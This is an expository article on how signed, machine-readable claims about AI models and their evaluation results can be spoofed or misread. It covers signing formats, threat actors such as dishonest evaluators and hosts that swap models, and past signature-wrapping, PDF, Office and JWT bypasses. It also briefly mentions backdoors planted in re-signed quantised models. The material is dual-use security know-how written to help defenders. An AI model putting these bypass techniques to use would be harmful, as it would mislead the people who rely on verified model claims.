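# Attack Surfaces of Signed Machine-Readable Claims About AI Models and Evaluations

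## What a signed claim about an AI model is

A signed claim about an AI model is a structured statement about the model, or about a test of it, together with a digital signature over that statement. Software can read each field of the statement and check the signature automatically. In most signed claims about models today, a publisher lists the files that make up a model and signs the list, so that anyone who downloads the files can check whether somebody has altered them. Signed claims can also cover facts that matter more for safety, such as how often a model gave harmful answers in a test or which data it was trained on.

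The signer is the party whose key produced the signature. The verifier is the person or program that checks the claim before relying on it, and the subject is the model, file or service the claim describes. An attacker may spoof a claim, so that the verifier accepts a statement the supposed signer never made. The verifier may also misread a genuine claim, for example by applying a test result to a different version of the model, or by taking a signature on a set of files for an endorsement of how the model behaves.

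### Digests, signatures, certificates and envelopes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. Changing a single bit of the input produces an unrelated digest. Some different inputs must share a digest, because there are more possible files than possible digests, but finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than is feasible. In practice, a digest therefore identifies one piece of data. A digest alone doesn't protect a file against tampering, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the digest published next to it.

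A digital signature closes that gap. The signer generates a private key sk, which stays secret, and a linked public key pk, which anyone may have. For a message m, Sign(sk, m) gives a signature s, and Verify(pk, m, s) gives yes or no. A signature made with the matching private key always passes. Nobody without that key can, in practice, produce a signature that passes for a message the key's holder never signed. Signing does not encrypt the message, so it stays readable. A yes means that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not establish who signed them, when they did so, or whether the statement is correct.

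A public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to link it to a name. A certificate is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party between two dates. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a key that the verifier has already decided to trust. Web browsers and signed PDF files use this system, under the X.509 standard. If someone steals a private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. A newer service, Sigstore, avoids long-lived keys. As OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires, and Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect and nobody can change without being noticed.

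The statement, signature and certificate have to travel together, so they are held in an outer structure called the envelope. DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) is deliberately small. COSE, a compact binary format, and the older PKCS#7 offer more features but take more work to implement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, compares the three and favours DSSE for model files. It also favours a detached signature, stored in a separate file, because putting signatures inside models would mean adapting every model format. Many schemes also rewrite the statement into one standard form before signing it, a step called canonicalisation, because two documents with the same fields in a different order have the same meaning but different digests.

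### An invented example and a seven-step check

Suppose an independent evaluator tests a model with 500 prompts from version v of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The model gives 12 harmful replies, a rate of 2.4%. The evaluator writes this result into a machine-readable statement and signs it.

| Part of the signed claim | Content in the example | Step that protects it |
|---|---|---|
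| The statement as a whole | Every field, as one run of bytes | 1. Find the signed bytes |
| Signature | A value computed with the evaluator's private key | 2. Verify the signature |
| Signer | The evaluator's name and certificate | 3. Identify the signer |
| Subject | The model's name and its digest d | 4. Match the subject |
| Date | 2 November 2026 | 5. Check the date |
| Benchmark | Its name and version v | 6. Read the content |
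| Result | 500 prompts, 12 harmful replies, 2.4% | 6. Read the content |

A verifier who wants to rely on the 2.4% figure has seven things to do.

1. Find the signed bytes. The software opens the envelope, picks out exactly the bytes that the signature covers, and hands only those to the later steps. A summary on a web page or a second copy of the result elsewhere in the file counts as unsigned.
2. Verify the signature. The software runs the mathematical check with the evaluator's public key. If anyone has changed the 12 to a 2, the check fails.
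3. Identify the signer. The certificate leads from the key to a name, and the verifier confirms that it accepts this name for this kind of statement. A flawless signature from a stranger is worth nothing here.
4. Match the subject. The verifier computes the digest of the model it is about to use and compares it with d. The model's name is no substitute, since anyone can give a file any name.
5. Check the date. The certificate must have been valid at the time of signing, nobody may have revoked it or the claim, and the result must be recent enough for the purpose. Signers write their own dates, so a signed time-stamp from an independent service is better evidence.
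6. Read the content. The verifier confirms that the document is an evaluation result, that the benchmark is version v and not an earlier one, and that 12 out of 500 does make 2.4%.
7. Decide. The verifier applies its own rule, for instance that it accepts a model with a rate of at most 3% from either of two named evaluators.

CoSAI orders the checks slightly differently. The user of a model first checks the signer's identity against a policy, then verifies the model's integrity, then checks any further contents against the same policy. Swapping the second and third steps is harmless as long as both finish before any program acts on the content. CoSAI also advises checking as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before the software loads the model into memory. A check at download doesn't protect against someone altering the file on disk later.

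Existing tools automate only some of the seven steps. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to verify the company's signed models. The user installs an open-source tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs one command. If the model is genuine, the screen then shows "Verification succeeded." This message covers the signature, the certificate and the files, but not test results, because the signature package for the files need not contain any. The user still has to decide whether to use the model.

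### The claimant model

CoSAI rests its recommendations on an idea that it calls the claimant model. The producer of a model or dataset makes one or more claims about it and signs each. Users decide whose claims to trust, check the signatures, and then believe the contents. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust its author less from then on. CoSAI distinguishes three forms:

- An integrity claim: identity A attests that model X has a certain digest.
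- A provenance claim: identity A attests that model X came out of process P with inputs I.
- A generic property claim: identity A attests that model X has property P.

The 2.4% result belongs to the third form, for which CoSAI gives a benchmark score as an example. Ordinary software already uses the first two forms. CoSAI added the third because it is hard to determine a machine-learning system's behaviour from its files.

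The forms differ a good deal in how far a verifier can test them unaided. Anyone who has the file can recompute a digest in minutes. Testing a provenance claim means repeating the process, which almost no one can do for a large training run. Testing the 2.4% figure means obtaining the model, the benchmark and the grading rules and rerunning the test. This takes some resources, but a second evaluator could do it.

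Every claim has a named party who vouches for it, and the arrangement needs no central judge of AI safety. Each organisation sets its own policy, which CoSAI argues makes it easier to react when part of the supply chain is compromised. A signature guarantees only that a claim came from the signer, not that it is true. The weak point is that the penalty for a false claim comes late, and only if somebody discovers it, so an evaluator whose tests nobody repeats risks little by signing a wrong number.

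### The main kinds of signed claim

The best-developed kind of signed claim covers model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which supports security work on open-source software, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that handles models of any format and size and works with plain key pairs, self-signed certificates or Sigstore. They built it because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, and the model passes through a public hub on the way. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), a single signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files and their digests.

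A model card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. If the card is among the signed files, the manifest covers it and a verifier can detect later changes, but software still cannot extract the test results from the card's prose. OMS writes its manifest in the in-toto format, in which a statement identifies its subjects by digest and then adds what the signer asserts about them. CoSAI points to a tighter arrangement, in which a producer could include the model card as another field among those assertions.

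An evaluation result can be a separate claim. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models after deployment, says an evaluation report should record the model, the test, the result, and that the test ran as described. The example has fields for the first three. Readers have only the evaluator's word for the fourth, unless a hardware attestation (a signed report from a chip about the software and data it is running) or a cryptographic proof adds evidence.

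Build provenance comes from ordinary software, where a build system signs a record of the source code and tools used to make a program. The equivalent record for a model would name the datasets, the training code and any earlier model the developer started from. CoSAI says that future releases of the OMS tools are meant to support signed provenance. Many software makers already publish a bill of materials, a list of a product's components, but these lists are not necessarily signed. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that files in SPDX 2.3, a version of a popular standard for these lists, are unsigned, so an attacker could alter the file digests inside them.

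The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body whose signed format began with photographs, video and other media. The January version of its specification (C2PA, 2026) divides a manifest into three parts. Assertions are individual statements about a file, such as which camera took a picture or what an editor changed. The claim is a data structure that refers to all the assertions. The signer signs the claim with a private key to produce the claim signature, which also protects the assertions because the claim holds their digests. A signed claim in the general sense therefore corresponds to the whole manifest, not just the part C2PA calls the claim.

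A manifest must contain two assertions (C2PA, 2025). One lists the actions taken on the file, such as creating or editing it. The other is the hard binding, one or more digests that tie the manifest to the file's exact bytes. A manifest may also list ingredients, which are the earlier files used to make the current one, each with its own history.

C2PA distinguishes the signer from the claim generator, the device or program that assembles the manifest. An assertion may come from the signer, or the generator may have gathered it while building the manifest. A reader who assumes that every assertion reflects the signer's knowledge can therefore be mistaken even when the signature is valid. C2PA also states that its format does not indicate whether the assertions are true.

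The AI guidance applies the same parts to a model. One assertion gives the type of model, another gives the address of its files, and a digest binds both to the actual data. The claim for a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a special purpose, lists the base model and the extra training data as ingredients. The guidance mentions links to model cards only as future work.

### Adoption in late 2026

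Signed model files are the only kind of signed claim about models in established use. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, which marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with the model between then and publication.

Adoption is more limited elsewhere. OpenSSF names Google's Kaggle alongside NGC as a model hub that has integrated OMS, but the same article describes the Kaggle work as an experiment with a prototype, which is the safer reading. Many people also run models in a form that the original developer has not signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied quantised models, which are compressed copies that fit on ordinary computers and that third parties often produce. The original developer's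 signature covers the full-size files, and the paper found that nothing in the current ecosystem generally lets outsiders verify that a compressed copy was made from those files.

Evaluation results remain mostly unsigned. Ansari examined the documentation of four large vendors in 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had offered tools that produce evaluation reports, but none of the three signed the results. OpenAI had scheduled its tool to shut down on 30 November. Ansari rates plain reporting as deployable now and cryptographically attestable results as still in research, which on the survey's scale means roughly five to ten years. That estimate is fair for proofs that a test ran correctly but too pessimistic for the 2.4% example, which needs only a key, a certificate and an agreed set of fields. Keys and certificates have been in use for decades, and choosing the fields requires agreement more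 than research.

The field is young. For example, the Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP), proposed in August 2026 as a common way to test AI agents, produces machine-readable reports but does not yet sign them. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) write in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that "any party in the chain could edit" the current release's reports. They plan to add digests of the test definition and the agent's version, and detached signatures over the report.

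Two further proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records covering, in order, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its deployment, and each reply. Each record contains the digest of the one before, so an auditor could trace a reply back to the training data. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for one run of a model inside protected hardware, and describes the receipt as evidence for a verifier to appraise rather than a verdict.

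Both are individual drafts with no official standing. Anyone may submit one, it lapses after six months at most, and the standard notice in Sharif's text warns against citing such drafts except as work in progress. Sharif labels the draft "Standards Track" on its first page in the hope that it will become a standard. The first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, expired on 2 October, though Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

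According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google sign their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Ansari notes that the signatures let the provider authenticate the reasoning but do not let third parties verify its provenance.

### What the law requires

No law or code of practice appears to require a developer or evaluator to publish a signed, machine-checkable claim about a model or its test results. The rules that sound closest, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, call for machine-readable marks on what models produce. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes how one company complies, with an invisible watermark in generated text and signed C2PA manifests in generated files such as images. These manifests are signed claims, but they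 state that Claude processed a file and contain no information about how Claude performed in a safety test.

The AI Act's one duty to sign is in Article 47, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up a signed declaration that the system conforms to the Act. The declaration concerns legal conformity, can be signed by hand, and need not include a digest of the model. Sharif's draft includes a list matching its records to the Act's articles on record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. The list is an argument about what signed records could help a company demonstrate, not a legal requirement to produce them.

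### Who might attack a signed claim

An outsider has no signing key and no part in making or delivering the model. In the example, the outsider might change the 12 to a 2, put the evaluator's name on an invented result, present the genuine claim with a different model, or present an old claim that a newer one has replaced. Steps 2 to 5 of the check address these attempts in order. The outsider is more likely to succeed by stealing a key or opening an account under a name that resembles a trusted one. Success then depends on how carefully the verifier identifies the signer.

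A distributor, such as a model hub, stores models and passes them on. Model signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model if the user receives the developer's own files and checks the developer's own signature. CoSAI states that signing has "completely eliminated" this risk, but the risk remains when the distributor has a legitimate reason to change the files. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest party who compresses a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, and then sign the result. The signature is valid because it correctly identifies the signer.

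The remedy would be to repeat the compression and compare digests. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such models on the Hugging Face hub. Of these, 198 contained a usable file, but none recorded enough about how its maker had produced it to pass their test. Incomplete records are part of the obstacle, since Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight test files exactly after supplying two missing settings themselves.

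A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Its customers see only replies and have no file to hash, so they cannot check that the model they are using is the one the claim describes. Sharif lists the obvious abuse, in which a provider quietly replaces a capable model with a cheaper one. The evaluator's claim about digest d would still be genuine, but it would no longer describe the model the customer is using. Ansari rated how well twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models hold up against different adversaries, and judged none of them adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

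A dishonest developer with a valid key can sign a false account of the training data, and the signature will still verify. The developer can also give the evaluator one model and release another. Outsiders who can obtain the released files can detect the switch by comparing the files' digest with the one in the signed claim. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, customers have no independent way to make that comparison.

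The remaining risk is a dishonest evaluator. An evaluator who counted 60 harmful replies can sign a statement that there were 12, or can sign without running the test at all. The claim will pass every step before its content is read, and the content will still be consistent, since 12 out of 500 is 2.4%. Only evidence from outside the claim can expose the falsehood: a second evaluator who repeats the test, a record of the run that the first evaluator could not have forged, or a history of the first evaluator's results failing to hold up.

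## Which part of a document is signed

An outsider without a signing key cannot make a new signature, but can sometimes change what a verifier reads while an old signature stays valid. Step 1 of the check, finding the signed bytes, is meant to prevent this. That step can be easy or hard, depending on where the signature is.

In the simpler layout, the signer signs the whole statement as one run of bytes and keeps the signature outside it, and the verifier checks all of those bytes. In the other layout, the signature sits inside the document it protects. This is convenient because a contract or login message can travel as a single file, and several people can sign different parts of it. But a signature cannot cover itself, because it does not exist until signing is finished. The document must therefore contain a reference, such as a label or a range of byte positions, that identifies the part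 the signature covers.

Two components then handle the document. The verification component follows the reference, computes the digest of the data it finds there and checks the signature. The application locates the data it needs separately, for example by taking the first test result in the file. Both normally arrive at the same data, but in an attack called signature wrapping, someone who can add material to the document may be able to make the application read different data without breaking the cryptography. In the example of the 500 prompts, the verification component would confirm the evaluator's original statement of 12 harmful replies, while the application would read a 2 that the evaluator never signed.

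### Signature wrapping in XML

XML is a text format that arranges named elements in a tree, and XML Signature is the standard way to sign it. A signer can sign a single element, which somebody else can then copy into a new document without breaking the signature. This is useful when a business document passes through several organisations that each add something. McIntosh and Austel (2005) showed in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* that an attacker can also exploit the ability to move signed elements. An element's meaning depends on its name, attributes, contents and position in the tree, but signatures, as people typically used them, protected only the first three.

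Their example was a paid service for share prices. A customer signs the body of a request, and the service checks the signature to confirm that the request comes from a paying customer. An attacker with a copy of the request moves the original body into a part of the message that the service ignores, and puts a new body in the usual place. The signature identifies the signed body by a label, so the service checks the signature against the old body. That body is unchanged, so the check passes, and the service answers the new request.

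McIntosh and Austel first proposed a stricter rule, under which the receiver requires a signature over the body at the exact place the application reads. That works for an element that every message must contain, but not for an optional one. If an attacker moves a signed reply address into the ignored part of the message, the service behaves as though the customer had given none. Requiring a signature on any reply address doesn't help, because the service finds no reply address to check. The sender has to sign a reference that gives the element's full path from the top of the document, so that the check fails if anybody moves the element. Optional fields matter in safety claims too, since removing a qualification can mislead a reader as badly as changing a number.

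In 2006 Rahaman, Schaad and Rits tried to repair the scheme by proposing that each message carry a record of its own structure, including the neighbours of the signed element. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk constructed counterexamples that defeated the proposal. They also found a more fundamental weakness. When the verification component checks part of a document but returns only yes or no for the whole, an attacker can alter the document substantially without changing the answer.

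Wrapping became a more serious threat with SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an XML format for logging in. An identity provider, such as an employer's login server, signs a claim about a user, called an assertion, and other websites rely on it to admit the user. In 2012, *On Breaking SAML*, by Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, reported that 11 of the 14 SAML products and services they had examined over 18 months were vulnerable to wrapping.

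The attacker in their tests needed only one signed assertion, which could have expired, and did not need to control the network. An attacker could get one by registering as an ordinary user of the identity provider. The team then listed the ways to arrange a genuine assertion, a forged assertion and the signature in one document. All three can sit at the same level of the tree (6 arrangements), they can be nested one inside another (6), or they can occupy two levels (12). Some of the 24 arrangements invalidate the signature or violate the SAML standard, but the list gave the team a systematic set of tests.

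Ten products failed against variants from this list. The eleventh, the widely used OpenSAML library, compared the label of the signed element with the label of the assertion it was about to use, and rejected documents in which two elements shared a label. A subtler variant still got through because a bug in the underlying XML library exempted some parts of a document from the search for duplicates. Two of the 14 products also skipped the signature check if the document contained no signature, and a third never checked the signature on the assertion at all.

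Signing the entire message did not reliably help. Three of the vulnerable products did this, but an attacker could still place the signed message inside a new one. The signature covered only the element its reference pointed to, which was now just part of what the receiver was sent.

Salesforce, one of the affected companies, responded with a simple patch that rejected any message with more than one assertion. Somorovsky and colleagues tested the patch by hand and thought it was secure. Some months later, their automated tool found a hiding place they had missed, and Salesforce had to repair the service again.

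### One module verifies, another reads

Somorovsky and colleagues explained the failures by modeling the receiving website as two modules, one that verifies signatures and one that processes assertions. In most products, the first module passed the second the whole document and a yes or no on whether the signature was valid. The second module then searched the document for an assertion by its own rules. The team therefore counted an attack as successful if the website based its decision on the forged assertion. Their definition ignores the result of the signature check because that result is correct in a wrapping attack.

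The model yields two repairs. In the first, which the paper calls "only-process-what-is-hashed", the verifying module passes on only the parts of the document that went into the digest. A forged assertion can then reach the second module only if it has a valid signature of its own, so the attacker's chance of success is no better than the chance of forging a signature.

The second repair keeps the document whole. The verifying module picks a random value r of l bits, attaches it to the signed element, and gives r to the second module, which accepts only an assertion marked with r. The attacker must either forge a signature, with probability p, or guess r, with probability 2^−l. The paper bounds the attacker's chance of success by max(p, 2^−l), and if r has 128 bits, the chance of guessing it is negligible.

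Both repairs are harder to deploy than to prove correct. The SAML format has no room for the extra mark, and some applications need the unsigned parts of a message as context. For those applications, the paper suggests a compromise called "see-what-is-signed", in which the verifying module deletes unsigned text and every unsigned element that contains nothing signed. The second module still receives the outline of the message, but no unsigned content that it could process by mistake.

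Two of the 14 products, Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp, withstood every test. Of these, the team could read only SimpleSAMLphp's code. SimpleSAMLphp copies each assertion into a separate structure, confirms that the signature refers to exactly that assertion, verifies the signature on the copy, and then uses only the copy. This is the filter in practice, and it is the study's best evidence that the explanation was right.

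### Patches that left the design in place

Wrapping attacks remained possible after these findings. *The Fragile Lock*, from the web-security company PortSwigger, describes complete login bypasses in SAML libraries for Ruby and PHP. The Ruby library used two XML parsers, which turn text into a structure that other software can use. One parser extracted the expected digest from the signature, and the other prepared the signed element so that the library could compute its actual digest. The parsers applied some XML rules differently, so a specially built document could make them select different signatures. The library then combined their results as if both came from the same signature.

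The second fault was in canonicalisation. The library had to convert the signed element to a standard form before computing its digest. When this step failed, the software continued with an empty string, whose digest is publicly known and the same for everyone. The digests then matched, although the check had covered nothing. PHP libraries shared this fault, but PortSwigger found that two other tools, the XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool, did not. The fault therefore came from how particular programs handled the error, and a careful program could avoid it.

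After an earlier PortSwigger attack, the Ruby library's maintainers had patched it to reject malformed documents and an old XML feature that the attack had used. The patch stopped that attack but left both parsers in place, and new disagreements between them soon emerged. PortSwigger argues that a lasting fix requires restructuring the libraries, even if some existing systems stop working with them. The Salesforce episode also suggests that blocking one arrangement of a document does little if the verifier and the application still search for the data separately.

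### Signed PDFs and changes after signing

A PDF signature identifies the signed part of the file by byte position, listing one range before the signature and one after it. PDF also allows incremental updates, in which software saves a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaves the earlier bytes alone. A file can therefore contain an untouched, correctly signed contract followed by an update that changes what appears on the screen.

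In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019) tested 22 PDF viewers and eight online validation services. They could alter a signed document without detection in 21 of the viewers and six of the services. One of the other two services rejected even genuine files, so they could not evaluate it. Some viewers treated a signature with missing information as valid, and others failed to report an update added after signing. A PDF version of signature wrapping worked against 17 of the viewers.

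The team blamed the PDF standard's lack of a procedure for verifying signatures, which left each developer to invent one, and viewers' tolerance of errors. Viewers open damaged files because users expect them to, so an attacker can use a defect that the viewer tolerates but the signature check does not detect.

Their repair is a short algorithm that pins down what the signature must cover. Let the first signed range start at byte a and have length b, let the second start at c and have length d, and let the file have N bytes. The verifier requires that

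a = 0, b > 0, c > b, d > 0 and c + d = N,

and that the gap between the ranges contains only the signature. In a file of 100,000 bytes with a signature between positions 60,000 and 70,000, the values are a = 0, b = 60,000, c = 70,000 and d = 30,000, so c + d is 100,000 as required. If somebody adds an update of 500 bytes, N becomes 100,500 and the check fails. The viewer can remain as tolerant as before when displaying a file, because the strictness applies only to the signature.

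The algorithm is awkward for contracts that two people sign. The second person signs through an incremental update, after which the first signature no longer covers the whole file. Mladenov and colleagues suggested showing users which revision each signature covered. Software makers mostly preferred to keep updates and compile lists of dangerous changes that would trigger a warning.

Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, bypassed those lists. Their attacker helps to prepare the document, as an employee or business partner might, and hides content in it before anyone signs it. After the signing, the attacker reveals the hidden content through an update that viewers treat as harmless. Sixteen of 29 viewers were vulnerable. Ten more had a limited vulnerability because they gave the same warning for a legitimate second signature as for a malicious change, so users could not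 tell the two apart from the warning. By December 2020, the makers of 15 viewers had fixed the flaws, and 11 viewers still had them.

The certifier of a PDF chooses which later changes to allow: none, filled-in forms and further signatures, or these plus annotations such as notes and highlighting. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) found that permitted additions could cover up the certified text and display something else. Annotations could do this in 15 of the 26 viewers tested, and added signatures could in eight. Only two viewers were secure against every attack in the study. The viewers were often following the standard correctly, so the flaw lay in the standard. Its designers had assumed that annotations would only comment on text, not hide it.

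### Signed Office documents

Office documents are packages of files: the main text, styles, fonts, images, and lists of how these fit together. A signature on a package works much like a manifest, with a digest for each protected file. It doesn't fully protect the document if the application uses files or references in the package that the signature doesn't cover.

Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2023) examined Microsoft Office's default file format in *Every Signature is Broken*. The standard allows partial signatures, and a signature protects only the existing entries in the file that lists the document's other parts. Someone can therefore add a file and a reference to it after signing. Office then displays signed and unsigned content together without distinguishing them. All the tested versions of Microsoft Office were vulnerable, as was its competitor OnlyOffice.

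Microsoft Office for Windows also did not check that the signature covered the list of digests, so an attacker could reuse a signature from elsewhere and attach a new list with correct digests for any content. OnlyOffice made this check and resisted the attack. On macOS, Microsoft Office displayed documents as protected by a signature without ever validating it, even when the signature file was empty.

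Rohlmann and colleagues also tried older XML wrapping attacks on OnlyOffice and the Windows versions of Office. None worked, evidently because developers had learned from the earlier research. But secure XML handling could not protect the parts of a document that the standard left unsigned. The researchers recommend signing the lists of files in full and limiting which files may contain visible text. They also recommend checking the signature before Office tries to repair a damaged document, because the repair could bring unsigned content into view. Microsoft acknowledged the flaws but decided that they did not need immediate attention.

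OpenDocument, the format used by LibreOffice and several rivals, requires a signature to cover nearly every file in the package. Rohlmann, Mainka and colleagues (2022), in *Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing*, still spoofed the content of signed documents in 17 of 18 applications and changed the signing time in 16. In 12, they could run macros (small programs inside a document) that the application should have blocked. One cause was that an application used one certificate to check the signature and a different one to decide whether to trust the signer. Signing nearly every file does not prevent such programming errors, but a software maker can fix them in its own product, whereas fixing the gaps in Microsoft's format requires a change to the standard.

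A signature also protects only the bytes it covers, not any file they link to. In Microsoft Office for Windows, a signed document can include an image by its web address. The signature covers the address but not the image, so whoever controls the website can replace the image later. A signed claim that links to a model or test report therefore needs to include a digest of the linked file with the address, as in C2PA's guidance for models.

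### Canonical JSON

Most new formats use JSON, a text format built from pairs of names and values, instead of XML. Copies of the same JSON data can differ in line breaks, field order and number format (2.4 or 2.40), so a scheme that signs the data rather than a particular file must first convert the data to a standard form, a step called canonicalisation.

RFC 8785, an internet specification published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman in 2020, defines a canonical form of JSON. To produce this form, software removes the spaces and line breaks between items, writes every number and string in one prescribed way, sorts the names in each object, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. Two parties who start from the same data therefore produce the same bytes. The signature remains valid even if a database stores the fields in another order. It can also be stored in a field of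 the object it protects, because the verifier can remove that field before computing the digest.

Canonicalisation prevents harmless differences in a document from invalidating its signature. It does not determine which copy of the data an application will read, and it adds code to the verification process. The verifier must parse and canonicalise a document that may come from an attacker before it can check the signature. The Ruby SAML library is an example of what can happen when canonicalisation fails and the code does not handle the error.

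Duplicate names are the best-known pitfall in JSON. An object might contain the name "harmful replies" twice, with the value 12 in one place and 2 in the other. RFC 8259, the current JSON standard, recommends unique names but does not require them, and it warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return both. The verifying component and the application may therefore read different values from the same document, even though its signature is valid. Canonicalisation can hide the problem, because if a parser silently drops one value, the canonical form will not contain it.

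RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names for this reason. It also restricts numbers to those that a common 64-bit format can represent. Above 2^53, roughly 9 × 10^15, that format cannot represent every whole number, so software may round two different figures to the same value and compute the same digest for both. The RFC recommends writing larger whole numbers as strings. It requires applications to check these restrictions and the document's own conventions, and to verify the signature, before acting on the data, and to abort if any step fails. These rules protect only a verifier that enforces them, and many ordinary JSON parsers accept duplicates and round large numbers without reporting an error.

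No one needs a canonical form if the evaluator signs the stored bytes exactly as they are and everyone passes on the same file. An intermediary then can't tidy the file or reorder its fields, even harmlessly, without invalidating the signature, but this matters little for a test result that should never change.

### Testing the repairs

Signing stored bytes would have prevented the empty-string failure, because the verifier would have had nothing to rewrite. But this is not enough on its own, since PDF signatures cover stored bytes and 21 of 22 viewers still failed in 2019. The signature also has to cover every byte the application uses. An embedded signature can do this only with strict rules about the gap that holds the signature and about later additions to the file.

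Verifying a signature before parsing the document keeps complicated software away from unauthenticated data. A check before the Office repair function ran would have exposed the added files. This order is impossible with an embedded XML signature, because the software must parse the document to find the signature. Software also has to parse an outer envelope, but a small envelope with a few fixed fields gives an attacker much less to exploit than a whole document.

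Passing on only the verified bytes is the most effective defense against wrapping, and it is supported by both a proof and the example of SimpleSAMLphp. It would also have limited the harm from the empty-string failure. If the Ruby library had returned the exact string it hashed, the application would have received an empty string and had nothing to act on. A programmer can easily break the rule by accident by calling a verification function, getting "true", and then reading the result from the original file. Libraries could prevent this mistake by returning the verified content instead of a yes or no.

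A single strict parser would have prevented the mismatch between the two parsers in the Ruby library. It cannot guarantee consistent results when one program searches the same document in two ways, as OpenSAML did. Verifiers also cannot all share one parser, because different organisations will use different programming languages. Strictness matters more than having one parser, because parsers that reject every ambiguous document cannot interpret the documents they accept differently.

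Rejecting a document on any error deals with a surprisingly large share of the cases. It would have stopped the SAML products from accepting unsigned documents, the PDF viewers from accepting incomplete signatures, and the libraries from continuing after a failed canonicalisation. The drawback is that some genuine documents will fail. This is a concern for makers of office software, whose customers want old and damaged files to open, but a verifier of safety claims can ask for a fresh copy.

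None of these measures deals with formats that permit changes after signing. With such a format, the verifier has to judge whether a change is harmless, and the PDF studies suggest that neither software makers nor standards writers do this reliably. A safer design gives each later statement its own signature. An evaluator would correct the 2.4% figure by publishing a new signed claim, and a reviewer would comment by signing a separate claim that refers to the original by its digest.

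### What AI claim formats do

The OpenSSF Model Signing format follows the safer layout. It places the manifest in a DSSE envelope, whose signature covers the content as a single byte string, and stores the envelope in a separate file beside the model. As with Office packages, the signature covers the model through a list of files, so a verifier needs to confirm that each listed file matches its digest and that the model folder contains no unlisted file that the software will load.

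Tsyrulnikov's proposed receipts for single model runs use COSE, which likewise signs its content as one byte string. If the detached signatures planned for the Evaluation Context Protocol cover the report file as stored, the report will not need a canonical form.

C2PA combines the two layouts. Its manifest usually sits inside the file it describes, so the file's digest has to skip the bytes that hold the manifest, much as a PDF signature skips its own bytes. Within the manifest, the signer signs the claim, including its digests of the assertions, as one byte string, so the verifier does not need to canonicalise anything. The verifier must still check that the skipped bytes contain only the manifest. C2PA also allows the manifest to be stored in a separate file, which suits a large model better than a photograph that people share on its own.

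CycloneDX, a widely used format for bills of materials, goes furthest towards embedding signatures. Since 2023 it has had fields for a model card, including performance figures. It allows signatures inside its XML documents, using XML Signature, and inside its JSON documents, using a format that depends on RFC 8785. None of the studies of SAML, PDF and Office documents tested CycloneDX, so they are not evidence that it is flawed. But a verifier who relies on an embedded CycloneDX signature needs the full set of precautions, including a strict parser and a way to pass the application only what the signature covered. A publisher can avoid most of that work by signing the finished file with a signature kept outside it.

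## How a signature is labelled: algorithm, key and document type

Besides a statement and a signature, an envelope usually names the algorithm that produced the signature, identifies the key that checks it, and gives the type of document inside. Verifying software has to read these labels before it can check the signature. At that point nothing in the envelope is authenticated, and an attacker may have chosen the labels to influence what the software does.

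The best public record of labelling failures involves JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), small signed documents that websites use mainly to log people in. A JWT has a header with the labels, a payload with the claims, and a signature that covers both. Signing the header stops anyone from changing the labels on an existing token, but an attacker who writes a new token can choose its labels.

### Letting the sender choose the algorithm

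In *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries*, McLean (2015) reviewed a number of JWT libraries and found the same two flaws in many of them. McLean traced both to the false assumption that software may take the algorithm from a header it has not yet verified.

The simpler flaw involved the algorithm "none". The JWT standard provides it for tokens whose integrity has already been verified by other means, and it was one of only two algorithms that every library had to support. Some libraries treated a token labelled "none" as though they had verified its signature. Spilman (2015), in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)*, pointed out that this happened even when the application had supplied a key, which is a clear sign that it expected a signature.

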